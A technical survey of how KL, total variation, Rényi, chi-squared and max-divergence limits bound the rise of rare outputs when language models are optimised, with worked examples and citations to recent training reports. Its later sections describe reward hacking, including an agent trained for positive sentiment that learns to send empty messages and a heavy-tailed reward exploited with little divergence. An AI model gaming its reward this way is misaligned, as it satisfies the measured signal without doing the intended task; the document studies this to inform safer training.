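# Bounding rare outputs of optimised language models with KL, Rényi and related divergences

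## Rare outputs, the reference model and the KL penalty

Developers usually finish a language model by optimising it, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. This also changes the frequency of outputs that nobody was looking for, including some that the original model produced perhaps once in a billion attempts. To limit how frequent such a rare output can become, researchers usually use a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Given the output's original probability and a limit on the divergence, an inequality caps the new probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the one that developers most often build into training. Total variation and the Rényi, chi-squared and max-divergences weight the same change differently, and some of them give much tighter caps.

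### From reference model to policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole output y in answer to a prompt x is the product of these:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over token sequences. The policy, P, is the optimised model's distribution for a given prompt. The reference model, Q, is the model before optimisation, whose parameters the developers save and keep fixed. It is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from worked examples, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run (Lambert, *Regularization*).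 The choice matters for rare outputs because switching the reference to a later checkpoint resets the measured drift to zero.

Reinforcement learning turns Q into P in many small steps. At each step the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an update to the parameters raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a verifier, such as a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

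Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the parameters, but the output it returns follows a new distribution, so it counts as a policy too. Suppose a set of outputs has probability q under the reference model and scores higher than everything else. Best-of-n returns an output from this set whenever at least one of the n draws belongs to it. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is roughly nq when q is tiny, so with n = 16 the set becomes about sixteen times as frequent.

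### One in a billion

Almost any particular long text is rare. An ordinary 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 37% each has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. It is therefore more useful to consider a set of outputs with something in common, such as every reply that contains working exploit code or every session in which an agent deletes the user's files. We call such a set a rare event E. For a given prompt, its base probability q = Q(E) is very small, and its new probability is p = P(E).

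Suppose that q is 10⁻⁹ on every prompt and that a service answers a billion prompts a day, so the event happens about once a day. If training multiplies its probability by a thousand, p is one in a million, and the event happens about a thousand times a day. A pre-release test with 10,000 samples would probably miss it in both cases, because the chance that it appears at least once is about one in 100,000 before training and about 1% after. A tester would need roughly three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the event at p = 10⁻⁶. A bound is appealing because it does not require anyone to have seen the event.

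The density ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the factor by which optimisation has changed the probability of one output. For an event E, p/q is the average density ratio of its outputs, weighted by their probabilities under Q. If an event becomes a thousand times more likely, at least one of its outputs must therefore have a density ratio of a thousand or more. The change can be small at every token, because an output's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If training doubles the probability of each of twenty tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the output becomes about a million times more likely.

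### The penalty and the chain rule

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(P||Q) = average under P of ln(P(y|x)/Q(y|x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises

average over prompts x of [average reward under P − β · KL(P||Q)]

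where the coefficient β sets the price of one nat of drift. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues carried over to language models in 2019. With β at zero, the same paper points out, the objective makes no reference to the original model at all.

Training code usually applies the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the common form: each token incurs β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, while the reward arrives only at the end of the output. The token penalties add up to the right total because KL obeys a chain rule. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) writes it for a first step and everything after it: the KL of the whole equals the KL of the first step plus the expected KL of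 the remainder, with the expectation taken under the policy. Repeating the split at every token gives

KL over sequences = sum over t of the average, over prefixes drawn from P, of the KL between the two next-token distributions

An average of 0.02 nats per token therefore comes to 10 nats over a 500-token answer, so it matters a good deal whether a published KL figure is per token or per answer. Because the prefixes come from the policy itself, a prefix that it reaches once in a million outputs adds only 0.00001 nats to the total, even if the KL from the reference model at that point is 10 nats.

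KL is finite only if the policy gives zero probability to every output that has zero probability under the reference model. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so this condition is usually met, but it doesn't rule out any outputs.

### Which direction of KL

KL is not symmetric. Reinforcement learning uses KL(P||Q), with the policy first. Practitioners call this the reverse KL because ordinary supervised training minimises a divergence with the model second. Lambert describes it as a large penalty for putting "substantial probability mass" where the reference model assigns little. The mass must be substantial because KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so an output that remains uncommon under the policy contributes little, however much its probability has grown.

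An identity in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the asymmetry exact. That paper applies it to the set of correct answers, but it holds for any event E:

KL(P||Q) = [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + p · (KL inside E) + (1 − p) · (KL outside E)

The last two terms compare how P and Q distribute probability among the outputs inside E, and among those outside it. They are never negative, and they are zero if the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within each group. The expression in square brackets is therefore the smallest KL divergence that can change the probability of E from q to p.

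Reducing an event's probability from q to p = 0 requires a KL divergence of −ln(1 − q), which is almost exactly q when q is small. For a one-in-a-billion event, this is a billionth of a nat. Raising the event's probability to one half requires about 9.7 nats, and making it certain requires 20.7. The divergence is not proportional to the growth in probability. A thousandfold rise, to 10⁻⁶, requires about six millionths of a nat. If Q were the first argument of the divergence instead, removing the event would require an infinite divergence, while raising its probability from one in a billion to one half would require only 0.69 nats.

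Training can remove a rare output with little KL divergence from the reference model. This is useful, up to a point, when the output is dangerous, but it also applies to rare outputs that someone would like to keep. If the reference model stops to question a certain kind of destructive command in only one session in 10,000, training can eliminate that behaviour with a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats.

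### Per prompt and on average

Everything so far concerns a single prompt. A per-prompt bound keeps KL(P||Q) below some limit for every prompt a user might type. The training objective contains only the average KL over the training prompts, which is weaker because the average can be small even when the divergence on some of those prompts is large.

Even when the average KL over the training prompts is small, the policy can change greatly on a few of them. A KL of 20.7 nats on a prompt is enough to make a one-in-a-billion event certain. If the average is 0.1 nats, this could happen on about one prompt in 200, or some 480 in a set of 100,000, provided that the policy matches the reference model on all the others. Nothing suggests that training typically produces such a policy, but a bound on the average KL cannot exclude it.

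The KL penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so other prompts have no weight in it. The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so updates made on mathematics problems also change its replies to medical questions, and the penalty does not measure that change unless the training set includes medical questions. This problem arises constantly with agents, because their context includes web pages and tool outputs that the developers did not write in advance.

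There is some evidence that a model's drift on the training prompts carries information about its behaviour on other prompts. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the KL between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. But this result is a poor guide to whether one rare output has become common on one unfamiliar prompt, because it concerns average performance on whole tasks and uses a KL with the original model as the first argument.

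### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, most implementations of training on human preferences still use the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues picked a target KL and let a controller raise β when the measured value was too high and lower it when it was too low, by at most 2% per update. Lambert's lecture slides, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, say that practice has since gone back to a small fixed β, or to none. This matters for anyone who wants a bound, because the controller at least steered the average divergence towards a chosen limit, whereas with a fixed β the divergence depends on how much reward the model gains by drifting from the reference model.

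The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book lists removing the KL penalty as a common practice in training for reasoning, and names Magistral, OpenReasonerZero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. It gives two reasons. Training runs had become longer, so keeping the model close to its starting point limited exploration. Rewards had also become harder to exploit, because a verifier that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The second reason holds for what the verifier checks, but it has less force for rare outputs, because a test of the final answer does not check the rest of the output.

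*GLM-5* (2026), a laboratory report published in February on the model of that name, states that its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". The loss retains two other restraints, neither of which refers to the original model. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or to lower it by more than 20%, relative to the policy that generated the current samples. A mask discards any token whose probabilities under the training software and the sampling software differ by more than a factor of two. The comparison point for clipping moves with the policy, so increases can compound, and 28 successive rises of 28% would multiply a probability by about a thousand.

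In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers first train specialist models by reinforcement learning, then merge more than ten of them into one model by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from the new model to the specialists. The policy comes first in each divergence, as usual, but the specialists take the place of the reference model. If a specialist has learned an undesirable behaviour, keeping the new model close to that specialist helps preserve the behaviour.

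Work on agents that use tools has moved practice further in the same direction. Lambert says that the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 contain neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their more pressing problem was drift between the policy being trained and the slightly different version that generated the samples. Instabilities were absent in sessions of fewer than five turns and grew once sessions passed ten. The restraints that now receive attention therefore serve to keep training stable, but a stable run can still produce a policy far from the initial one.

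The measured drift in such runs is concentrated in a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team of Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next-token distributions before and after reasoning training, along outputs that the trained model had written for competition mathematics problems. With no KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence. In a second, more tightly constrained run, the share was over 98%. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL. They mostly computed it after cutting off the least likely tokens, but checks against estimates of the full distributions gave similar results. Even without the cut-off, this measure barely registers changes in rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from a billionth to a millionth at some position, the divergence grows by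 less than a millionth of a nat, and the position still counts as unchanged.

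## Total variation and KL divergence on a rare event

Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation barely registers changes in rare outputs, and its definition makes the reason easy to see. For a given prompt, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = largest |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E = ½ × sum over y of |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

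The two expressions agree because the difference in probability is greatest for the set of all outputs that training has made more likely, and the probability this set gains equals the probability the other outputs lose. Total variation equals 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows. It is therefore 0 when the two models are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. If the total variation is 0.001, the models share 99.9% of their probability.

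### An additive limit

Suppose that the total variation is at most δ. The difference p − q for a rare event E is one of the differences over which the maximum runs, so it cannot exceed δ either:

p ≤ q + δ

A policy can reach this limit by moving probability δ from other outputs to E. The limit is informative for common events. If the reference model refuses 30% of the time on some prompt and δ is 0.001, the policy refuses between 29.9% and 30.1% of the time. But δ is the same for every event, however rare. For an event with q = 10⁻⁹, the limit is 0.001000001, about a million times q, and for an event that the reference model never produces, it is still 0.001.

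Consider a policy that uses up this allowance. Training raises the probability of a rare event from q = 10⁻⁹ to p = 10⁻³ and shrinks every other output by the same factor, about 0.999. The total variation is 0.001. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(1,000,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats

The event has become a million times more likely, even though both numbers look small. On a service that answers a billion prompts a day, it would go from happening about once a day to about a million times a day.

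A developer could keep the probability of this event below one in a million by choosing a much smaller δ, just under 10⁻⁶. But the bound applies to every event, including a correct answer, so training could raise the probability of a correct answer on a given prompt by no more than a millionth and would achieve almost nothing.

### The exact limit from KL

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain KL divergence as the evidence an observer can expect to gain from the policy's outputs that the policy, not the reference model, wrote them. In the example, 999 outputs in 1,000 each favour the reference model by 0.001 nats. The remaining one favours the policy by 13.8 nats, but it is so rare that the average is only 0.0128 nats in the policy's favour.

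To turn a KL budget into a limit on p, one can discard everything about an output except whether it belongs to E. Each output becomes a "yes" or a "no", and "yes" has probability p under the policy and q under the reference model. The data-processing inequality states that transforming the outputs in this way can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the labels is at most the KL divergence between the full outputs. If the budget is K, then

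p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

The left-hand side is the bracketed expression in the earlier identity for KL(P||Q). *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) carries out the same reduction for all f-divergences, which include total variation and chi-squared as well as KL, so the reduction gives bounds for those too.

When p is above q, the left-hand side grows with p, so the certificate is the value of p in this range at which the left-hand side equals K. This value has no formula in elementary functions, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error.

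This certificate is the best possible given only q and K. If p is the value it gives, then multiplying the probability of every output inside E by p/q, and of every output outside E by (1 − p)/(1 − q), produces a valid policy. Outputs keep their relative probabilities within each group, so all of the divergence comes from whether an output is in E, and the KL is exactly K. The million-fold example is a reweighting of this kind, so a KL budget of 0.0128 nats allows it and no smaller budget would.

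A simpler form is easier to use by hand. Expanding the logarithms gives

p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − h(p) ≤ K

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The second term is never negative, and h(p) is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Dropping the one and replacing the other leaves

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive this as a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often a guess must be wrong. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) uses the same bound to limit overfitting. It measures information in bits, so its formula has 1 where the one above has ln 2. It also shows that the bound is tight, using an example in which p is one half and q tends to zero. For instance, raising a one-in-a-billion event to probability one half takes 9.7 nats, and the simple formula gives 50% for that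 divergence.

This approximation is poor when the budget K is small, because ln 2 is then much larger than K. With K = 0.01 nats and q = 10⁻⁹, it gives a limit of 3.4%, while the exact limit is 0.079%. A better approximation for small budgets is p × (ln(p/q) − 1) ≤ K, which holds because (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is at least −p.

### Rarity enters through a logarithm

With a budget of 1 nat and q = 10⁻⁶, the exact certificate allows p to reach about 9.5%. If the event is a million times rarer, with q = 10⁻¹², the limit falls only to 4.3%. Total variation would give almost the same limit for both events, so the KL bound is some improvement, but it is far from guaranteeing that rare events stay rare.

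Statisticians have found the same slow decline when studying how wrong a model of extreme events could be. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives the largest probability that any distribution within a fixed f-divergence of a reference model can give to an extreme outcome. For a KL limit of K, this is roughly K/ln(K/q) when the outcome's probability q under the reference model is very small. It falls slowly as q shrinks because q appears only inside the logarithm.

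A modest KL budget of K = 0.01 nats can guarantee that an event's probability stays below one in a million only if its base probability is below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. At the earlier figure of 37% per token, this is roughly the probability of one particular text of 10,000 tokens. A KL budget can therefore limit the reproduction of one exact, very long string, but behaviours that a safety team would name, such as deleting a user's files, cover enormous numbers of strings and have far higher base probabilities.

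The certificate also holds for averages over prompts, so an average KL bounds the total number of incidents across those prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the same inequality holds when K is the average KL over a set of prompts and p and q are the average probabilities of the event. An average KL of 0.1 nats with an average q of 10⁻⁹ limits the event to 0.68% of all answers. The earlier calculation, in which the event became certain on about one prompt in 200, is within this limit because it amounts to 0.5% of answers.

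### What Pinsker's inequality loses

Many papers go from KL to probabilities by way of total variation, using Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(K/2)

According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Pinsker published the first bound relating total variation and KL divergence in 1964, and Csiszár and Kullback published their own versions in 1967. The 2009 paper defines total variation without the factor of one half, which doubles its value and makes the upper bound √(2K), where K is the KL divergence.

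Pinsker's inequality is popular because it is simple and holds for every event at once. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, points out that if the reward is bounded, the inequality also limits the gain in average reward to a constant times √K. Earlier experiments had found the same √K growth.

To cover every event, however, Pinsker's inequality has to allow for the one that is easiest to shift, and this is an event with a probability near one half. With 0.01 nats, a policy really can raise an event from 50% to 57%. The inequality then grants the same seven percentage points to all other events, including those that 0.01 nats could never raise so far. The loss is small for common events and very large for rare ones, as a direct calculation shows:

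| Base probability q | Exact limit on p, K = 0.01 | Limit through Pinsker, K = 0.01 | Exact limit on p, K = 1 | Limit through Pinsker, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 69% | 81% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.82% | 7.2% | 22% | 71% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.16% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.079% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.052% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 71% |

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) contains a safety guarantee of this type. It concerns companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. The proposed method scores each training response piece by piece with a guardrail model, a separate classifier that detects unsafe text. Where the text looks safe, the model learns to imitate it. Where it looks unsafe, a KL term pulls the model back towards the original. The paper then bounds the share of responses that are harmful:

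harm after training ≤ harm before training + √(2K) + the guardrail's worst-case miss rate

Here K is the KL divergence over whole responses, averaged over prompts. The appendix uses Pinsker's inequality to obtain a KL term of √(K/2), then doubles it to √(2K) "for tidiness". At K = 0.01 nats, the printed theorem allows a rise of 14 percentage points, and the tighter version allows 7.

Whether a 7-point guarantee is useful depends on the original model's probability of harm. In the paper's tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o judged about 90% of the original model's responses safe, leaving about 10% judged harmful. The guarantee would then limit harmful responses to 17%, which is useful, and the exact certificate would lower the limit to 14.5%. For a harm with a base probability of one in a million, the same guarantee allows about 7% of responses to be harmful, which is 70,000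 times the base probability. The exact certificate lowers that limit to 0.16%, still about 1,600 times the base probability.

Some of the loss is avoidable. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the exact two-outcome inequality is always at least as tight as any of its relaxations, and recommends solving it numerically. It also covers a refined Pinsker inequality that is better suited to small probabilities. For an event that has become more likely, the refinement gives (p − q)² ≤ 2pK, so the probability of a very rare event cannot rise much above 2K. At K = 0.01 nats, 2K is 2%, compared with 7% from the standard Pinsker inequality, but for q = 10⁻⁹ this is still about 25 times the exact limit.

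Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(K/2), which reaches 1 at K = 2 nats, so it excludes nothing from that point on. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, in its most common form, bounds total variation by 1 − ½e⁻ᴷ, which is always less than 1. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed feedback, uses the smaller of the two bounds, switching at about 1.63 nats. In its simulations the combined bound always held, but at small KL it was about ten times too loose. The switch helps little with rare events. At 10 nats, Bretagnolle–Huber allows a total variation of 0.99998, while the exact certificate for q = 10⁻⁹ is 52%.

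The conflict between safety and learning remains even with the exact certificate. Limiting the KL divergence to six millionths of a nat keeps a one-in-a-billion event below one in a million. By Pinsker's inequality, which is nearly exact for probabilities near 50%, the same limit would let a model's success rate on a task rise from 50% to at most 50.17%.

### Is KL sensitive to the tail?

Researchers often prefer KL to other measures because it contains the density ratio, which is very large when an output goes from very rare to common. Cohen and colleagues call KL a "safety-conscious" way of keeping two policies close, since it can be large where measures based on plain differences in probability stay small. They write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference model, "this method ensures they remain very unlikely".

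One good argument against a total variation limit is a proof that the only actions whose probability rises under it are those that are optimal for the reward, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. If the reward is flawed and the optimal actions are the dangerous ones, the limit lets the policy move probability onto them. A finite KL divergence also ensures that outcomes impossible under the reference model stay impossible, which a total variation limit does not.

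But the claim about unlikely outcomes doesn't follow from the claim about impossible ones, because KL multiplies each log ratio by the policy's probability. In the million-fold example, the event makes up a thousandth of the policy's outputs, so it contributes only 0.0138 nats. If the event had started at 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, raising it to the same level would have made it 10¹⁵ times more likely but contributed only 0.0345 nats. The contribution grows very slowly as the starting probability falls and becomes infinite only at zero, a probability that ordinary language models never assign.

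In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a policy that copies the reference model except that it produces a very unlikely output with a small probability α. If the reference model gives that output probability q, the KL divergence is about α ln(α/q). They show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited reward this way with almost no KL divergence. They also give an example in which a KL penalty would strongly restrain the policy. They searched for token strings that a reward model scored highly, and considered a policy that produces the best one 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2-chat. The KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, because Llama 2-chat gives that exact string a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. If a one-in-a-billion category of behaviour took up the same 1% of outputs, the KL divergence could be as low as 0.15 nats.

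The answer therefore depends on the size of the budget as well as the rarity of the event. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They built the policy so that its total KL from the reference model, Mixtral, could not exceed a budget for the whole conversation, which they set at 10 or 20 nats. For an event with q = 10⁻⁹, the certificate is 52% at 10 nats and 97% at 20, even though 10 nats is only about 0.04 nats per token over a 256-token transcript.

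With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. These led to empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half of the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. After those, the conversation had a pattern of silence, so the reference model also assigned a higher probability to further empty messages. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence but could not stay silent reliably.

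A certificate has to use the reference model's own q, since an estimate from data on how people behave may be far too low. Ten nats is enough to make an event certain if its base probability is at least one in 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to a student. They suggest that the reference model gives such simple patterns more probability than people do, because a model that learns by imitation cannot rule them out in unfamiliar situations.

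A certificate can also be much too pessimistic about a particular policy. By Mroueh's formula, best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. For an event with an original probability of one in a billion, this KL bound limits the new probability to about 10%, but best-of-16 can make the event at most sixteen times more likely. Its density ratios never exceed 16, but KL averages their logarithms, and the largest ratio cannot be recovered from that average. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) instead uses Rényi divergences, whose higher orders give large density ratios more weight.

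## Rényi, chi-squared and max-divergence

The Rényi divergences form a family with one adjustable number, the order α. The higher the order, the more the large density ratios count. For orders above 1, the definition in van Erven and Harremoës (2012), *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a reference paper on the family, amounts to

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln(average under Q of (P(y|x)/Q(y|x))^α)

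Averaging over the policy's own outputs instead gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture:

D_α(P||Q) = ln([average under P of (P(y|x)/Q(y|x))^(α−1)]^(1/(α−1)))

The expression inside the logarithm is a power mean of the density ratio. At α = 2 it is the arithmetic mean. As α tends to 1 it approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the KL divergence. As α tends to infinity it approaches the largest density ratio, whose logarithm is the max-divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so bounding either one bounds the other.

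The million-fold example from the discussion of total variation shows how far these means can differ. One in 1,000 of the policy's outputs has a density ratio of a million, and the rest have a ratio of 0.999. The geometric mean is 1.013, the ordinary mean is about 1,001 and the largest ratio is a million. Taking logarithms gives a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats, an order-2 divergence of 6.9 nats and a max-divergence of 13.8 nats. The Rényi divergence is 1.4 nats at order 1.5 and 13.0 nats at order 10.

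The Rényi divergence between two given models never decreases as its order increases, because a power mean never decreases as its exponent increases. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for all orders. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply Rényi divergence to language models and argue that a fixed limit on it bounds the reward in cases where a fixed limit on KL divergence can fail to.

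### From a budget to a certificate

The probability of a rare event under the policy is the average, under the reference model, of the density ratio multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for outputs in E and 0 for all others. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product to the product of two power means. Here it gives

p ≤ [average under Q of (P(y|x)/Q(y|x))^α]^(1/α) × q^((α−1)/α)

The second factor is so simple because raising an indicator to any positive power leaves it unchanged, and its average is q. If the divergence of order α is at most R, the average in square brackets is at most e^((α−1)R). Substituting this gives the certificate:

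p ≤ (q·e^R)^((α−1)/α)

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation. The certificate is familiar in research on differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output distribution can change when one person's data is added or removed. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, presents it as a guarantee about "bad outcomes". Someone deciding whether to contribute their data can label any set of outputs as bad, and the inequality limits how much more likely that set becomes if they contribute it.

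At order 2 the certificate is p ≤ √(q·e^R), or equivalently √(q(1 + chi-squared)). It depends on the square root of the base probability q, whereas the KL certificate depends on its logarithm. With a budget of 1 nat, making the event a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², lowers the order-2 limit a thousandfold but lowers the KL limit only from 9.5% to 4.3%.

For max-divergence the exponent becomes 1:

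p ≤ q·e^R

This also follows from the definition, since p/q for an event is an average of density ratios and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the max-divergence equals the logarithm of the largest p/q over all events. Limiting the max-divergence therefore limits how many times more likely any rare output can become.

Rényi bounds of finite order give a limit between multiplicative and additive. Mironov proves that for any small probability δ, the new probability of an event is at most δ or e^R·δ^(−1/(α−1)) times its base probability, whichever is larger. With R = 1 nat, α = 10 and δ set to one in a million, each event's probability either stays at or below one in a million or grows by a factor of at most 12.6. With α = 2 and the same R and δ, the bound on the factor is 2.7 million.

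Hölder's inequality gives away a little because it ignores the outputs outside E. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the data-processing inequality for every order, so the method behind the exact KL certificate works here too. Reducing each output to "in E" or "not in E" gives

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)R)

and the largest p that satisfies this is the exact limit. The table compares the two for a budget of 1 nat. Its last column gives the exact limit for a much more common event, such as a correct answer that the reference model finds 10% of the time.

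| Order | Hölder limit, q = 10⁻⁶ | Exact limit, q = 10⁻⁶ | Exact limit, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | none | 9.5% | 69% |
| 1.1 | 31% | 5.6% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 0.76% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 49% |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |

Hölder's inequality gives a good enough bound from about order 2 upwards. Near order 1 the bound is loose, and at order 1 its exponent is zero, so it excludes nothing. Comparing the Hölder bound at order 1.1 with the exact KL limit could therefore suggest that order 1.1 protects less than KL, but the exact limits show that it protects more.

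### One nat is not the same budget at every order

The table makes higher orders look better than they are. Since the divergence never falls as the order rises, every policy within 1 nat at order 2 is also within 1 nat of KL, but not the reverse. The million-fold example, for instance, is well within 1 nat of KL but far outside it at order 2. A budget of 1 nat at a higher order therefore allows fewer policies, and some of those it excludes are useful. A model that gives the correct answer 10% of the time can reach 69% under the KL budget but only 27% under the max-divergence budget.

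A fairer comparison sets the budgets so that each allows the same amount of learning. Suppose a developer wants to let the probability of the correct answer rise from 10% to 50%. This requires 0.51 nats of KL, 1.02 nats at order 2, or 1.61 nats of max-divergence. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can then reach 5.2% under KL, 0.13% at order 2, and five in a million under max-divergence. Higher orders still give much more protection for the same learning, but the advantage of order 2 over KL falls from a factor of about 70 in the table to about 40.

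The divergences also differ in how much learning they allow for the same protection. Keeping a one-in-a-billion event below one in a million takes a KL budget of about six millionths of a nat, which lets a success rate of 50% rise to no more than 50.17%. At Rényi order 2, it takes about 0.001 nats, and the success rate can rise to 51.6%. Under max-divergence, it takes 6.9 nats, which lets any output become up to a thousand times more likely, so the success rate can rise to 100%.

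The clearest argument for max-divergence is that it limits how many times more likely any output can become. Making a correct answer certain when it already had a probability of one half only requires doubling its probability, so the limit hardly interferes. The same limit prevents a rare event from becoming a million times more likely. Rényi divergence of order 2 is far more sensitive to rare events than KL, but with q = 10⁻⁹ even a thousandfold rise adds only 0.001 nats. The contribution becomes large only once p is well above the square root of q, here about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

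### The same policy under each measure

Best-of-16 allows a comparison without any choice of budgets, because the policy is fixed and its divergences have known upper limits. Mroueh gives one for every order:

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) × ln(nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1))

For n = 16, this is ln(256/31), or 2.11 nats, at order 2. It tends to ln 16, or 2.77 nats, as the order grows, and to the KL value, ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, as the order approaches 1.

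For an event with q = 10⁻⁶, the exact certificate from the KL value allows a probability of up to 16.5%. The order-2 Rényi value lowers this limit to 0.29%, the order-10 value to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, and max-divergence to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the event contains the highest-scoring outputs, its probability under best-of-16 is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁶, which is below the max-divergence limit by less than one part in 100,000. The max-divergence of best-of-16 is about one nat larger than its KL divergence, but it gives a limit about 10,000 times lower.

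Many papers have used the KL formula for best-of-n as if it were exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, but the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For n = 16, this bound is 480 times that probability, which is negligible for long texts but can matter for one-word answers.

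For certificates, an upper bound on the divergence is enough. Using the exact KL divergence would tighten the limit somewhat where the formula is loose, but it would not make KL responsive to rare outputs. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible answers. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. They observe that the KL divergence levels off early and rises again only when n approaches 10,000, at which point best-of-n starts to find the top answer regularly. By direct calculation for the flat part, the probability of the top answer rises from 0.3% to 1% between n = 30 and n = 100, while the KL divergence rises only from 1.39 to 1.41 nats. The max-divergence rises from 3.4 to 4.6 nats, in step with the answer's growth.

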